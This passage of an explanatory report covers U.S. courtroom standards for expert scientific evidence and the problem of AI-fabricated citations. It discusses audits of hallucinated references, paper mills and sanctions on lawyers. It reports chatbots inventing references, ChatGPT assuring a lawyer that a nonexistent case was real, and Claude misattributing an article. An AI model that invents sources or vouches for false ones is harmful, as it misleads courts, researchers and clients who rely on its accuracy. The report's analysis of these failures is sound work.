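# Courtroom standards for scientific reliability when the cited literature may be machine-fabricated

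## What must a court decide before it hears scientific evidence, and where does the cited literature come in?

In the United States, most scientific evidence reaches a court through expert witnesses, such as toxicologists, engineers and DNA analysts, whom one side hires to give an opinion. If the other side objects, the judge must decide whether the science behind the opinion is sound enough for the court to hear. Federal courts and most state courts use a reliability test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993). Some states, including several of the largest, keep an older test from the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia's *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires a method to be generally accepted in its field. Judges who apply either test draw on published research, and both tests date from a time when judges had little reason to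 doubt that a cited article existed. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce references to studies that don't exist, and people use them to write published papers with invented data.

Admissibility is whether the judge lets the fact-finder (the jury, or the judge in a trial without one) consider a piece of evidence, and weight is how much the fact-finder believes it once it is admitted. The party that offers the evidence, called its proponent, has to show that it is admissible. The judge's duty to test expert testimony before admitting it is called gatekeeping.

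### Why opinions need a gate

Unlike an ordinary witness, who describes what she saw or heard, an expert may give opinions, including opinions about events she never witnessed. The Supreme Court explained in *Daubert* that the law allows this on the assumption that the opinion will rest on the knowledge and experience of a discipline. Jurors are badly placed to check that assumption. The Court quoted a trial judge, Jack Weinstein, who wrote that expert evidence "can be both powerful and quite misleading" because it is hard to evaluate. Some federal courts discourage trial judges from calling a witness an "expert" in front of jurors, out of concern for the effect on the jury, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges.

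### From general acceptance to reliability

The *Frye* test came out of the murder trial of James Frye, who had confessed to killing a Washington doctor and then withdrew the confession. His lawyers wanted the jury to hear from the psychologist William Moulton Marston, because Frye had passed Marston's blood-pressure test for lying. In one account, retold in *Frye's Backstory* (2014), the lawyers gave the trial judge Marston's dissertation and some other scientific papers. The judge spent five minutes on them and ruled the next day that Marston could not testify. The Court of Appeals upheld that ruling in a two-page opinion that cites no scientific work. It held that courts would go a long way in admitting testimony deduced from a recognised principle, but that the principle "must be sufficiently established to have gained general acceptance" in its field. The court found that the deception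 test had no such standing among physiologists and psychologists. A judge applying *Frye* therefore has to find out what a scientific community thinks, a job the National Academies compare to counting heads.

In *Daubert*, the families of two children born with serious birth defects blamed Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug the mothers had taken during pregnancy. The manufacturer's expert swore that he had reviewed all the literature, more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and that no study had found that the drug caused malformations. The families did not dispute this summary but offered eight experts of their own, who relied on test-tube and animal studies, the drug's chemical structure, and a new analysis of data from the published human studies. The lower courts refused to hear these experts under *Frye*, partly because nobody had published the new analysis or put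 it through peer review, in which other scientists scrutinize a paper before a journal accepts it.

The Supreme Court set that decision aside. Congress had enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975, and nothing in Rule 702, the rule on expert testimony, made general acceptance a precondition. The Court read a different limit into the rule's phrase "scientific knowledge": the judge must make sure that scientific testimony is both relevant and reliable. It offered five considerations for judging reliability:

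- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards control how people carry it out;
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

None of these factors is decisive, and courts may consider others. The Court called publication "a relevant, though not dispositive, consideration". It reasoned that submitting work to other scientists makes it more likely that somebody will notice a flaw in the method, but that publication "does not necessarily correlate with reliability", and some sound ideas are too new or too narrow to have been published.

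Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in part, objected that the majority was asking judges to become "amateur scientists". The objection has force, because judges could no longer defer entirely to the field. The majority also left an ambiguity that courts argued over for the next thirty years. It required judges to find testimony reliable before admitting it, but then described cross-examination and contrary evidence as the traditional means of attacking "shaky but admissible evidence". Some courts took this as permission to admit shaky testimony and let the jury decide how much weight to give it, a reading that the National Academies call mistaken.

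When the case went back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, the families lost again. The court gave published work a larger role than the Supreme Court had. The judges held that research an expert did before and apart from any lawsuit is good evidence of sound method. An expert without such research must instead explain her method and cite an objective source for it, such as a learned treatise or an article in a reputable journal.

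### Joiner and Kumho Tire

Four years later, in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court majority read the cited studies one at a time. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed his exposure to PCBs, toxic chemicals in the fluid of the transformers he repaired. In the animal studies his experts cited, infant mice were injected with massive doses and developed a different cancer. The experts also cited four studies of human populations. The first covered an Italian capacitor plant, and its authors had found no grounds for linking the lung cancer deaths to exposure there. The second, an unpublished report on a Monsanto plant, found an increase in lung cancer deaths that was not statistically significant. The third, of Norwegian cable workers, never mentioned PCBs. The people in the fourth, from Japan, had also swallowed toxic rice oil.

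The Court concluded that a judge may exclude an opinion where "there is simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion". A judge need not accept a link between the two that rests only on the expert's word (*ipse dixit*). Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed with this part of the decision. He thought the majority had rejected the studies one at a time, although the experts had relied on all of them together, as scientists often do.

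*Joiner* also held that appeal courts review a decision to admit or exclude an expert for abuse of discretion, a deferential standard under which a reasonable ruling stands even if the appeal judges would have decided otherwise. Two trial judges can therefore reach opposite results on similar testimony, and both rulings may be upheld.

In the last of the three cases, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), an engineer had used his own four-factor test to blame a fatal blowout on a defective tire. The Court extended the judge's duty from scientific testimony to all expert testimony and gave judges wide latitude over which of the *Daubert* considerations to use. As the National Academies recount it, the aim is to hold an expert in court to "the same level of intellectual rigor" that experts in the field practise outside it. That benchmark suits the problem of invented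 references fairly well, since a toxicologist who cited nonexistent sources in a journal submission would face criticism from her colleagues.

### What Rule 702 requires now

Federal rule-makers wrote the three decisions into Rule 702 in 2000 and tightened the rule in December 2023. The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) requires that a witness first be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The proponent must then meet four conditions.

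Condition (a) is that the expert's knowledge will help the fact-finder understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact. Condition (b) is that the testimony rests on "sufficient facts or data", which is a requirement about quantity. In *Stephens v. Union Pacific Railroad* (2019), two experts attributed a man's cancer to asbestos on his father's work clothes without any information about how much asbestos the father had been exposed to at work, and the Ninth Circuit held that they had too little information to support their opinions. Condition (c) requires reliable principles and methods, and courts mostly apply the *Daubert* considerations to this condition. Condition (d), which the 2023 amendment reworded, is that the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the facts. An expert who uses a sound method but claims more than it can support does not meet this condition.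 For example, a mobile-phone analyst who can place a phone only within a general area may not testify to its exact position.

The more important change in 2023 concerned the burden of proof. Under the rule's new wording, the proponent must demonstrate "to the court" that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony satisfies each condition. This standard already existed under Rule 104(a), which makes the judge decide preliminary questions about admissibility without being bound by the evidence rules, except those on privilege. A judge can therefore read a study that the jury may never see. The rule-makers' advisory committee found that many courts had nonetheless been treating whether an expert had a sufficient basis, and whether she had applied her method properly, as questions of weight for the jury. In its note in the U.S. Code, the committee calls those rulings "an incorrect application"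 of the rules.

Some challenges still go to weight rather than admissibility. The committee's example is an expert who has a sufficient basis for an opinion but has not read every study. The proponent does not have to show that the opinion is correct, only that the expert reached it reliably, and the committee warned judges against nitpicking. A judge does not have to make a finding unless someone objects, so the court may never consider whether a reference is fabricated if the opposing side overlooks it.

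The amendment has not ended the dispute over whether the judge or the jury should assess an expert's factual basis. Union Carbide asked the Supreme Court to review a case about injuries from ethylene oxide. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) contended that two federal appeals courts always leave challenges to that basis to the jury, while five others require the judge to find it sufficient first. The woman suing the company replied that "there is no fissure" between the courts, according to *Woman: Supreme Court Review Not Needed* (2026) from Mealey's, a legal news service. The Supreme Court declined the case on 26 May 2026, Mealey's reported in *High Court Refuses To Hear Challenge To Expert Ruling* (2026). That refusal does not decide who was right. Judges also disagree about whether a fake citation affects the admissibility of expert testimony or only its weight.

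### Which states use which test

Only a minority of states use *Frye*, but they include four of the six most populous: California, New York, Pennsylvania and Illinois. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Admissibility of Expert Testimony Chart* (2018, last updated March 2026) lists California and Illinois as *Frye* states. LexVisio's *The States of Daubert After Florida* (2019) lists Pennsylvania and New York, along with Illinois, Minnesota and Washington. The Drug and Device Law Blog, written by lawyers who follow product-liability cases, also describes New York as a *Frye* state in its discussion of recent AI rulings.

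Sources disagree on how to classify California. ALFA International, a network of law firms, describes the state's test as "Kelly-Frye" general acceptance, with a limited power for judges to check that an opinion rests on the kind of material experts reasonably use. LexVisio counted California among the states with a modified *Daubert* test.

The other two of the six, Texas and Florida, now follow *Daubert* in some form. Florida switched in May 2019. Crowell & Moring's *Maryland Joins "Supermajority" of States Adopting Daubert Standard* records that Maryland followed about fifteen months later, though the Matthiesen chart still lists Maryland under *Frye*. Texas applies its own version, which puts unusual emphasis on the literature. In *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v. Havner*, its supreme court did not require publication but told judges to be "especially skeptical" of scientific evidence that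 had not been published or peer reviewed.

### Where published studies enter

Published research comes into this process at four points, and one paper can serve at all of them.

Most often, a study is part of the basis for an expert's opinion. A journal article is hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom by someone the other side cannot question, and courts normally exclude hearsay. Rule 703 lets an expert rely on such material if experts in the field would reasonably do so. The rule-makers justified this by pointing to doctors, who make life-and-death decisions based on reports and records written by others. In *Nicholson v. Biomet* (2022), an appeals court let a biomedical engineer draw on medical literature and reports because engineers who design implants use them. The jury then hears the opinion, but the proponent may show jurors the underlying material only if its value in helping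 them assess the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. Reasonable reliance under Rule 703 depends on the type of source. A peer-reviewed toxicology study is the right type, and neither Rule 703 nor Rule 702 requires the proponent to give the judge a copy.

Studies also serve as proof that a method has passed peer review. When the Sixth Circuit considered STRmix, a program that estimates whether a person's DNA is present in a mixed sample, it counted more than 50 peer-reviewed articles in the program's favour, though it also considered error rates and laboratory standards (*United States v. Gissantaner*, 2021). Articles are easy to count, and *Predatory Journals, Retractions, and Manipulation*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, suggests why judges without scientific training like this consideration. The others are vague, whereas peer review seems to be either present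 or absent, whatever the quality of the review.

The same body of work can show that a method is generally accepted, which is the whole question under *Frye* and one of several factors under *Daubert*. For this purpose, any single result matters less to a judge than how many researchers use or endorse the method, and the literature is one source of that information.

Finally, a lawyer can have part of a publication read aloud to the jury. Rule 803(18) makes an exception to the hearsay ban for learned treatises, periodicals and pamphlets. An expert must have relied on the passage in her testimony or been questioned about it on cross-examination, and someone must establish that the publication is a reliable authority. The expert can do this herself, even for an article that supports her own testimony. Another expert can also do it, or the judge can take judicial notice. The jury can treat the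 passage as true but cannot take the document into the jury room.

### Three ways a source can be false

A hypothetical case shows how the possible defects differ. A woman who cleaned aircraft parts for twenty years develops kidney disease and sues the maker of the solvent she used. Her toxicologist writes that long exposure to the solvent doubles the risk of kidney disease, and cites a 2019 study of 4,000 aircraft mechanics in an established journal of occupational medicine.

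A cited study may not exist, even when the journal is real and the volume number fits the year. The named authors may be working toxicologists. Anyone who looks up the cited page will find something else there. According to the Drug and Device Law Blog, an expert on AI in the Minnesota case *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025) admitted to citing two nonexistent academic articles.

Language models invent references because they write by predicting which words are likely to come next, and references have such a regular form that a model can easily combine plausible surnames, a title and a journal, whether or not the paper exists. Unless the software also searches a database, it does not check the result against real publications. Training tends to make the problem worse when it rewards a confident answer over an admission of ignorance.

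The toxicologist's reference may instead be a misdescribed source. The article exists, but it measured liver enzymes in rats, or it followed the mechanics and found no extra kidney disease. Someone has to read the article to discover this, as the justices did in *Joiner*, where human experts, without using AI, had relied on a study that never mentioned the chemical at issue. The term also covers the milder fault of citing a genuine, relevant article under the wrong title or authors. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), lawyers used the chatbot Claude to format citations, and it gave a fictitious title and inaccurate authors to an article that a person had found by an ordinary search.

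The article may instead be a fabricated study. It is in the journal under the right title, and it reports what the toxicologist says it reports, but the 4,000 mechanics never existed and someone made up the data. According to *Predatory Journals, Retractions, and Manipulation*, articles like this come from paper mills, businesses that write and sell fake research, often through trained scientists whose work looks good enough to get past reviewers. The toxicologist may have read every page and believed it. A judge who compares the paper with her opinion, as in *Joiner*, will find no gap between them, and its publication in a peer-reviewed journal will count in her favour. Exposing the fabrication would take the raw data, an inquiry at the mechanics' supposed workplaces, or a retraction (the journal's formal withdrawal of the paper), which could come after the verdict.

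## How much of the scientific literature is machine-fabricated?

A cited study can be false in three ways: it may not exist, it may be misdescribed, or it may be fabricated. Nonexistent studies are the easiest to count, because software can look up every title in a paper's reference list. Researchers who did this in 2026 found invented references in a small but fast-growing share of papers. The evidence that AI is responsible is fairly good for invented references but poor for fabricated studies.

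### A count of invented references in medicine

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the best-known count of fabricated references in a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. They examined 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. Those papers contained 125.6 million references. According to HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026), the researchers kept the 97.1 million that had an identification number from PubMed, the main American index of biomedical literature, and excluded the other 23%.

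Their software fetched the record behind each number and compared it with the reference (CIDRAP, *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, 2026). When the two did not match, the software filtered out likely false alarms and then searched PubMed, Google Scholar and the publication databases Crossref and OpenAlex. A reference counted as invented if it appeared in none of them, and as an ordinary error if it matched a real publication under a different number.

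The researchers found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. By 2025 the rate had risen to one paper in 458, and for early 2026 (up to 18 February) it was one in 277. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two, and Topaz told Retraction Watch (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026) that many of these were probably honest mistakes by authors who had not checked what an AI tool gave them. A few papers had many more. In a 2025 article on a type of urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fake, though they fitted the article's narrow subject and named real urologists as authors. Review articles, which experts often cite because they summarize a whole field, had a rate 57% higher than other papers.

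The count has errors in both directions. When the researchers tested their software, 91% of the references it flagged were invented, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may be genuine. They did not estimate how many invented references it missed, a limitation that Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out. It probably missed many, because a study that does not exist has no PubMed number of its own, and the software could catch an invented reference only if that reference carried another paper's number. Fakes are more likely among the 23% of references without a number, which the team did not check. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, also told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too little detail about its AI-assisted method.

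At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to a statement from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the co-authors works. An expert who checks one of these papers for a correction or retraction notice before citing it will therefore almost never find a notice.

### A much larger estimate

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, statistically analyzed 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Three of their four sources were repositories of preprints, papers that authors post before or without peer review. The fourth was a random tenth of recent papers in PubMed Central.

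They searched for each title in large databases, used a language model to remove items that weren't academic references and to repair badly extracted titles, and looked up the remainder in Google Scholar. Some references still had no match. That does not make them fake, because databases have gaps and software misreads titles, and both were true before chatbots existed. The researchers therefore used the years before 2023 as a baseline and attributed only the later excess to AI:

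invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share expected from the baseline

If 1% of references in a repository had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, the method would give an estimate of 0.4% for the invented share, but it would not identify which ones were invented. The actual estimates for August 2025 differed widely between repositories.

| Repository | Main fields | Papers examined | Share of references invented |
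|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 1,465,145 | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 261,928 | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 421,698 | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 374,807 | 0.27% |

The researchers estimated 146,932 invented references across the four in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

About one in 52 references on SSRN (1.91%) is invented, seven times the rate in PubMed Central. This matters for experts on economics and law because scholars in those fields post working papers on SSRN, often long before a journal publishes them. An economist testifying about lost profits may well cite such papers or borrow references from them. But the SSRN rate is an average over all the social sciences and humanities, and the risk is probably lower for well-known authors. Senior authors on SSRN whose papers contained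 invented references had published 73% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors.

The two audits are hard to reconcile. For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 invented references in a single month, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. The gap is partly because Topaz and colleagues counted only references that failed a series of individual checks and carried a PubMed number. The statistical method used by Zhao and colleagues isn't limited to such references, but it would also pick up any other change since 2022 that made references harder to match, such as a shift towards obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues nonetheless consider their figure a lower bound, because they checked only titles and ignored small differences. They also accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, and they found that a growing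 number of nonexistent works have entries there because papers cite them. One paper in 277 is therefore probably too low, though it isn't clear by how much.

In the larger audit, invented references were spread thinly over many papers, and a good journal offered limited protection against them. Rates were markedly higher in the least influential tenth of biomedical journals and markedly lower in the most influential tenth, but between those groups they showed no clear relation to a journal's standing. The researchers also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

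### Is AI the cause?

Both teams found that the steepest rise in invented references began in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to the 100 to 200 days between submission and publication. This cannot fully explain the delay, because preprints appear within days and show it too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came with later AI tools that search for literature and add citations automatically. They also found more invented references in arXiv fields and individual papers whose wording suggested heavier AI use. The correlation across fields was moderate (0.44).

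This is decent circumstantial evidence, but neither team observed how any particular reference was written. Topaz and colleagues said that paper mills and changes in which journals PubMed indexes could also have contributed.

Invented references are also older than chatbots. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. Software flagged 2,530 references, which sixteen assistants then checked by hand over about a month. On average, 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 contained an invalid reference, compared with 1.61% in 2025. Some invalid references were to real works with badly wrong details, but most were untraceable. One 2022 paper, for example, cited a conference talk that is not in that conference's proceedings.

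The increase was sharper in computational linguistics, the field that studies language models. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from six of the field's conferences and checked the suspicious references by hand. They found 20 affected papers in 2024 (0.28%) and 275 in 2025 (2.59%). The share was 3.7% at the last conference of 2025. The researchers call these figures a lower bound because they gave authors the benefit of the doubt and looked only at certain kinds of reference. They also warn that some affected authors may have copied a bad entry from Google Scholar or reference-management software rather than used a chatbot.

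The numbers were still rising in 2026 in at least one other field, computing education. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) confirmed 3 invented references in papers from the field's main American conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers were affected. Researchers in these fields took up AI early, so the rates there are a poor guide to toxicology or engineering.

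### What this means for an expert who cites 100 papers

Suppose that the toxicologist in the solvent case cites 100 papers drawn at random from the biomedical literature of early 2026. At the rate in *The Lancet*, each has a 276 in 277 chance of containing no invented reference. The chance that all 100 are clean is that fraction multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 70%. The chance that at least one contains an invented reference is therefore:

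1 − (1 − 1/277)^100 ≈ 30%

The answer would be 3.5% at the 2023 rate and 87% at a rate of one paper in 50. The higher rate is plausible, because the share of papers with an invented reference rose by at least two percentage points in every repository that Zhao and colleagues studied.

This does not mean that 30% of such reports are unsound. In this example, the toxicologist's own 100 citations are all real, and the invented references appear in the reference lists of the papers she cites. If one of those papers reports kidney function measurements from 500 workers and cites a nonexistent study in its introduction, the false citation does not make the measurements less reliable. Her opinion also probably depends on only a handful of the 100 papers.

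An invented reference is a more serious problem when it is part of the evidence. Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who study research integrity, make this distinction in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* and are most concerned about citations that function as data. A review article that combines ten studies of solvent exposure is much weaker evidence if three of them do not exist. If the toxicologist took her estimate of a doubled risk of kidney disease from that review, her opinion has a real problem, even though the review exists and says what she claims.

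Real experts do not choose papers at random, either. Many will cite mostly older work, from years when invented references were rare, although an expert who prefers recent reviews faces a higher risk. The 30% is best read as the chance that a diligent opponent could find an invented reference somewhere in the literature behind the report. Whether that reference damages the opinion depends on what it was cited to support.

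### How often chatbots invent references

The expert's own reference list may include fabricated entries if she compiled it with a chatbot. The risk depends largely on whether the chatbot searches for sources or writes references from what it learned in training.

Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested three chatbots in March 2026 with search switched off. They asked each chatbot for ten recent references on each of ten topics in the intensive care of brain injuries. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which chatbot had produced them. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. Many of the others contained errors, and only 31% of GPT-5.3's references were completely accurate, so a lawyer checking its list would find real sources described incorrectly as well as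 invented ones.

Larger tests without search gave similarly wide ranges. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models and found invention rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are slightly too high, because about one in ten of a sample of supposedly invented references turned out to be real. Every model did worse when asked for recent work than for classics, which is a problem for expert witnesses, who often need the latest research on a narrow question. Haiku 4.5 also did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, so newer models were not always better.

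One possible reason is that newer models cite more sources. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer versions of several Chinese models without internet access. The 2026 models cited far more sources than the 2025 models, so each answer would contain more invented ones. The researchers conjecture that developers now train models to find and cite sources with a search tool, and that the models keep citing when the tool is missing.

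Access to search usually reduces how often chatbots invent references. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, no tool invented any references on four cardiology topics when researchers asked for up to ten. When they asked for longer lists, 17% of ChatGPT-5's references were fabricated, all of them after the eleventh item and nearly all on one emerging topic. *Trust, truth and transparency* tested nine models on surgical questions and found that five, including Grok 4, invented no references, while the older Grok 3 invented 34% of its references. But *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that the default version of ChatGPT-5 invented 195 of 2,736 references (7%) on orthopaedic guidelines, and that fewer than half were correct in every detail.

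Two other tests are less encouraging. Xu and colleagues asked thirteen models for computer science references and found invention rates from 14% to 95%. Turning search on did not consistently help. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten systems from 2025 that could search the web. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited were dead and had no record in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. "Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report, had a higher average rate than ordinary chatbots with search (10.7% against 4.8%), but Google's agent and OpenAI's differed widely. A false address can accompany a real article, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the others.

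Anyone who quotes such figures in court should check when the tests were run. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% of ChatGPT's references did not exist. The article appeared in October 2026, but the tests date from August and September 2024. Even the March 2026 results describe models that companies have since replaced, and none of these tests covers the models released in the second half of 2026.

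### Fabricated studies and paper mills

A fabricated study passes all the checks described so far, because it exists and its references may all be real. Counting such studies requires finding the people who produce them or waiting for journals to retract them.

Most of the evidence concerns paper mills. *Authorship-for-Sale* (Dominy, 2026) reports that first authorship of a genuine paper already accepted by a journal might cost several thousand dollars, and a lower place on the author list costs less. An AI-written manuscript in a fake journal costs a few hundred dollars. A genuine paper with a false author list may still contain good data, so the categories "paper-mill paper" and "fabricated study" overlap only partly. One operation, the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network, placed 120 fake papers in 56 journals over ten years, with 312 scientists taking part. Some of those journals came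 from legitimate publishers, so a court would have little reason to suspect the papers in them.

Investigators look for patterns across papers, such as co-authors with no plausible reason to work together (an oncologist and an oceanographer writing about astronomy, for example) or a group of papers that cite one another unusually often. While looking for invented references, Topaz and colleagues found the same two authors at the centre of 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025. Those papers contained 15 invented references in total, on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria.

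Leslie McIntosh of Digital Science, a research technology company, told Dominy that paper mills account for an estimated 2% of submissions to journals. This is the most useful figure available, but it is rough because it counts submissions, some of which journals reject, and averages across all disciplines. Retraction counts are no better as a measure, because a retraction can come years after publication and the total depends on how hard publishers look. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record, and *From prohibition to integration* names paper mills as a substantial contributor.

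Formulaic papers drawn from public health datasets are a related problem. Large health surveys, such as the American NHANES, make their data publicly available. An author can pick one exposure and one disease, run a standard analysis, have a language model write up the result, and repeat the process with another pair. Such a paper may contain nothing invented. But someone who tests 100 unrelated pairs at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five to look connected by chance, and readers may see only those five. A paper linking solvent levels in blood to kidney disease could be one of them. Estimates of paper-mill output do not measure how common these papers are, because an honest but careless researcher can write one too.

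It is hard to say how much AI has added to any of this. Dominy attributes the recent boom in paper mills partly to the ease of producing credible manuscripts with AI, which is plausible, but offers no measurement. The same article reports that McIntosh first detected an increase in authorship for sale in 2016 and a sharp rise in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, which suggests the problem started earlier. Software that claims to recognize AI-written text cannot settle the question, since one such program judged the Declaration of Independence to be 98.51% machine-written. Even a perfect detector would show only who wrote the sentences. It could flag a careful study because a chatbot had polished the English, and miss fake data that a person had typed out, possibly including the data for the 4,000 imaginary mechanics.

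## What have courts done to lawyers who cited cases that do not exist?

Courts first encountered invented sources in legal briefs, and they later extended the penalties they developed for lawyers to expert witnesses. US courts have usually responded with a warning or a fine of a few thousand dollars. Some judges have suspended lawyers or dismissed claims, especially when the lawyers hid what had happened. The number of new cases seems to have fallen during 2026, though probably more because of better software than because of the penalties.

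### What a lawyer's signature promises

Federal trial courts get their main power to punish false citations from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a brief certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its contents, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them. People who represent themselves certify the same things when they sign. The rule limits any sanction to what is enough to deter the lawyer, or others in her position, from doing the same thing.

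Often the judge, rather than the opponent, raises the matter. The judge must then order the lawyer to explain why the lawyer should not be sanctioned (an order to show cause). *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, describes how courts disagree about what else the judge must find in these cases. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith, and the Ninth Circuit ordinarily requires conduct close to contempt of court. Judges in the Tenth Circuit, which includes Kansas, ask only whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document.

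Appeals courts discipline lawyers under their own rules and the profession's ethics rules, which include duties of competence and candor. Rule 11 does not apply in these courts.

### Mata v. Avianca

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued the airline Avianca in New York over a knee injury from a serving cart. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, one of the passenger's lawyers, used ChatGPT to research the reply, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without reading the cases it cited, six of which did not exist.

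Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find several of the cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel could not find them either, and ordered LoDuca to file copies. The plaintiff's lawyers then filed what looked like extracts from the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and it had answered that it was.

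Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and under Rule 11 he imposed a single $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge named on an invented opinion. He noted that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth when Avianca first raised the problem. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes a line from Castel's decision that appeal courts now repeat to other lawyers: "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Because the line applies the existing words of Rule 11, judges needed no new rule about AI.

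### Everyone who signs is responsible

The false citations in *Lexos* concerned the Daubert test. Lexos was suing Overstock over patents on changing a cursor's image on a website. Overstock asked the court to exclude testimony from Lexos's technical expert, who had left out half of the agreed definition of "cursor image". Sandeep Seth, a lawyer with more than thirty years' experience, told ChatGPT to act as a judge and write an order denying the request. He put the authorities it produced into Lexos's brief without checking them.

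Judge Julie Robinson listed eleven problems with the brief. One case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, did not exist, and its docket number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Robinson had presided over. Most of the other cases were real, but the brief gave them invented quotations or holdings, many of which favoured admitting flawed expert testimony. In one of these cases, the appeal court had actually upheld the exclusion of an opinion based on a wrong definition, and in another, the judge had excluded both disputed experts. A judge who trusted the brief would have been badly misled about how courts apply *Daubert*.

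Only Seth had used ChatGPT, and his colleagues did not know. Robinson still found that all five lawyers who signed had violated Rule 11, because a signer cannot delegate the duty to check. One of the firms had banned AI, but the ban did not apply to Seth, who worked elsewhere, and did not require anyone to check citations. Robinson set the penalties according to each lawyer's part in the two affected briefs.

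| Lawyer | Part in the briefs | Penalty beyond a public rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth | Used ChatGPT and did not check the results | $5,000, loss of permission to appear in the case, and a duty to report himself to state disciplinary authorities |
| Christopher Joe, lead lawyer | Read neither brief | $3,000 and an order to set up checking procedures at his firm |
| Kenneth Kula | Read neither brief | $3,000 |
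| David Cooper, local lawyer | Read both on the day they were due but did not check the citations | $1,000 |
| Michael Doell, junior lawyer | Drafted other passages and made small edits | None |

The ruling also hurt the client, Lexos. Robinson struck the brief and refused to let the company substitute new authorities, which left it only three of its original case citations to defend its expert.

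### Hiding the source makes it worse

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit imposed the heaviest penalty in these cases in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), an asylum case. Mike Sethi had signed an opening brief that cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to two real cases that do not contain them. The government's reply did not mention these errors. Sethi's colleague William Rounds found the two fake cases while preparing for oral argument. Sethi then told the court that they were typing errors for *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, which exist but do not support the points in the brief.

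At the hearing, Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI, and then conceded that somebody might have. He also revealed that a writer without a law licence had drafted the brief and that no licensed lawyer had read the cases in it.

Although the clients won their case, the judges fined Sethi and Rounds $2,500 each and suspended both from practice before the court for six months. The two also had to send the order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must state under penalty of perjury whether AI was used in a filing. The court said the penalties were severe because of the repeated dishonesty, and that an early admission and apology might have earned a lesser penalty.

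The court did not punish the use of AI itself. A lawyer breaks the rules "at the point of signing and filing", and it generally makes no difference whether a false citation came from software or a person. The signer must read each case and make sure it supports the argument, not just confirm that it exists. The judges thought misdescribed cases may be more dangerous than nonexistent ones in the long run, because finding the error often takes a close reading.

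### From invented law to invented facts

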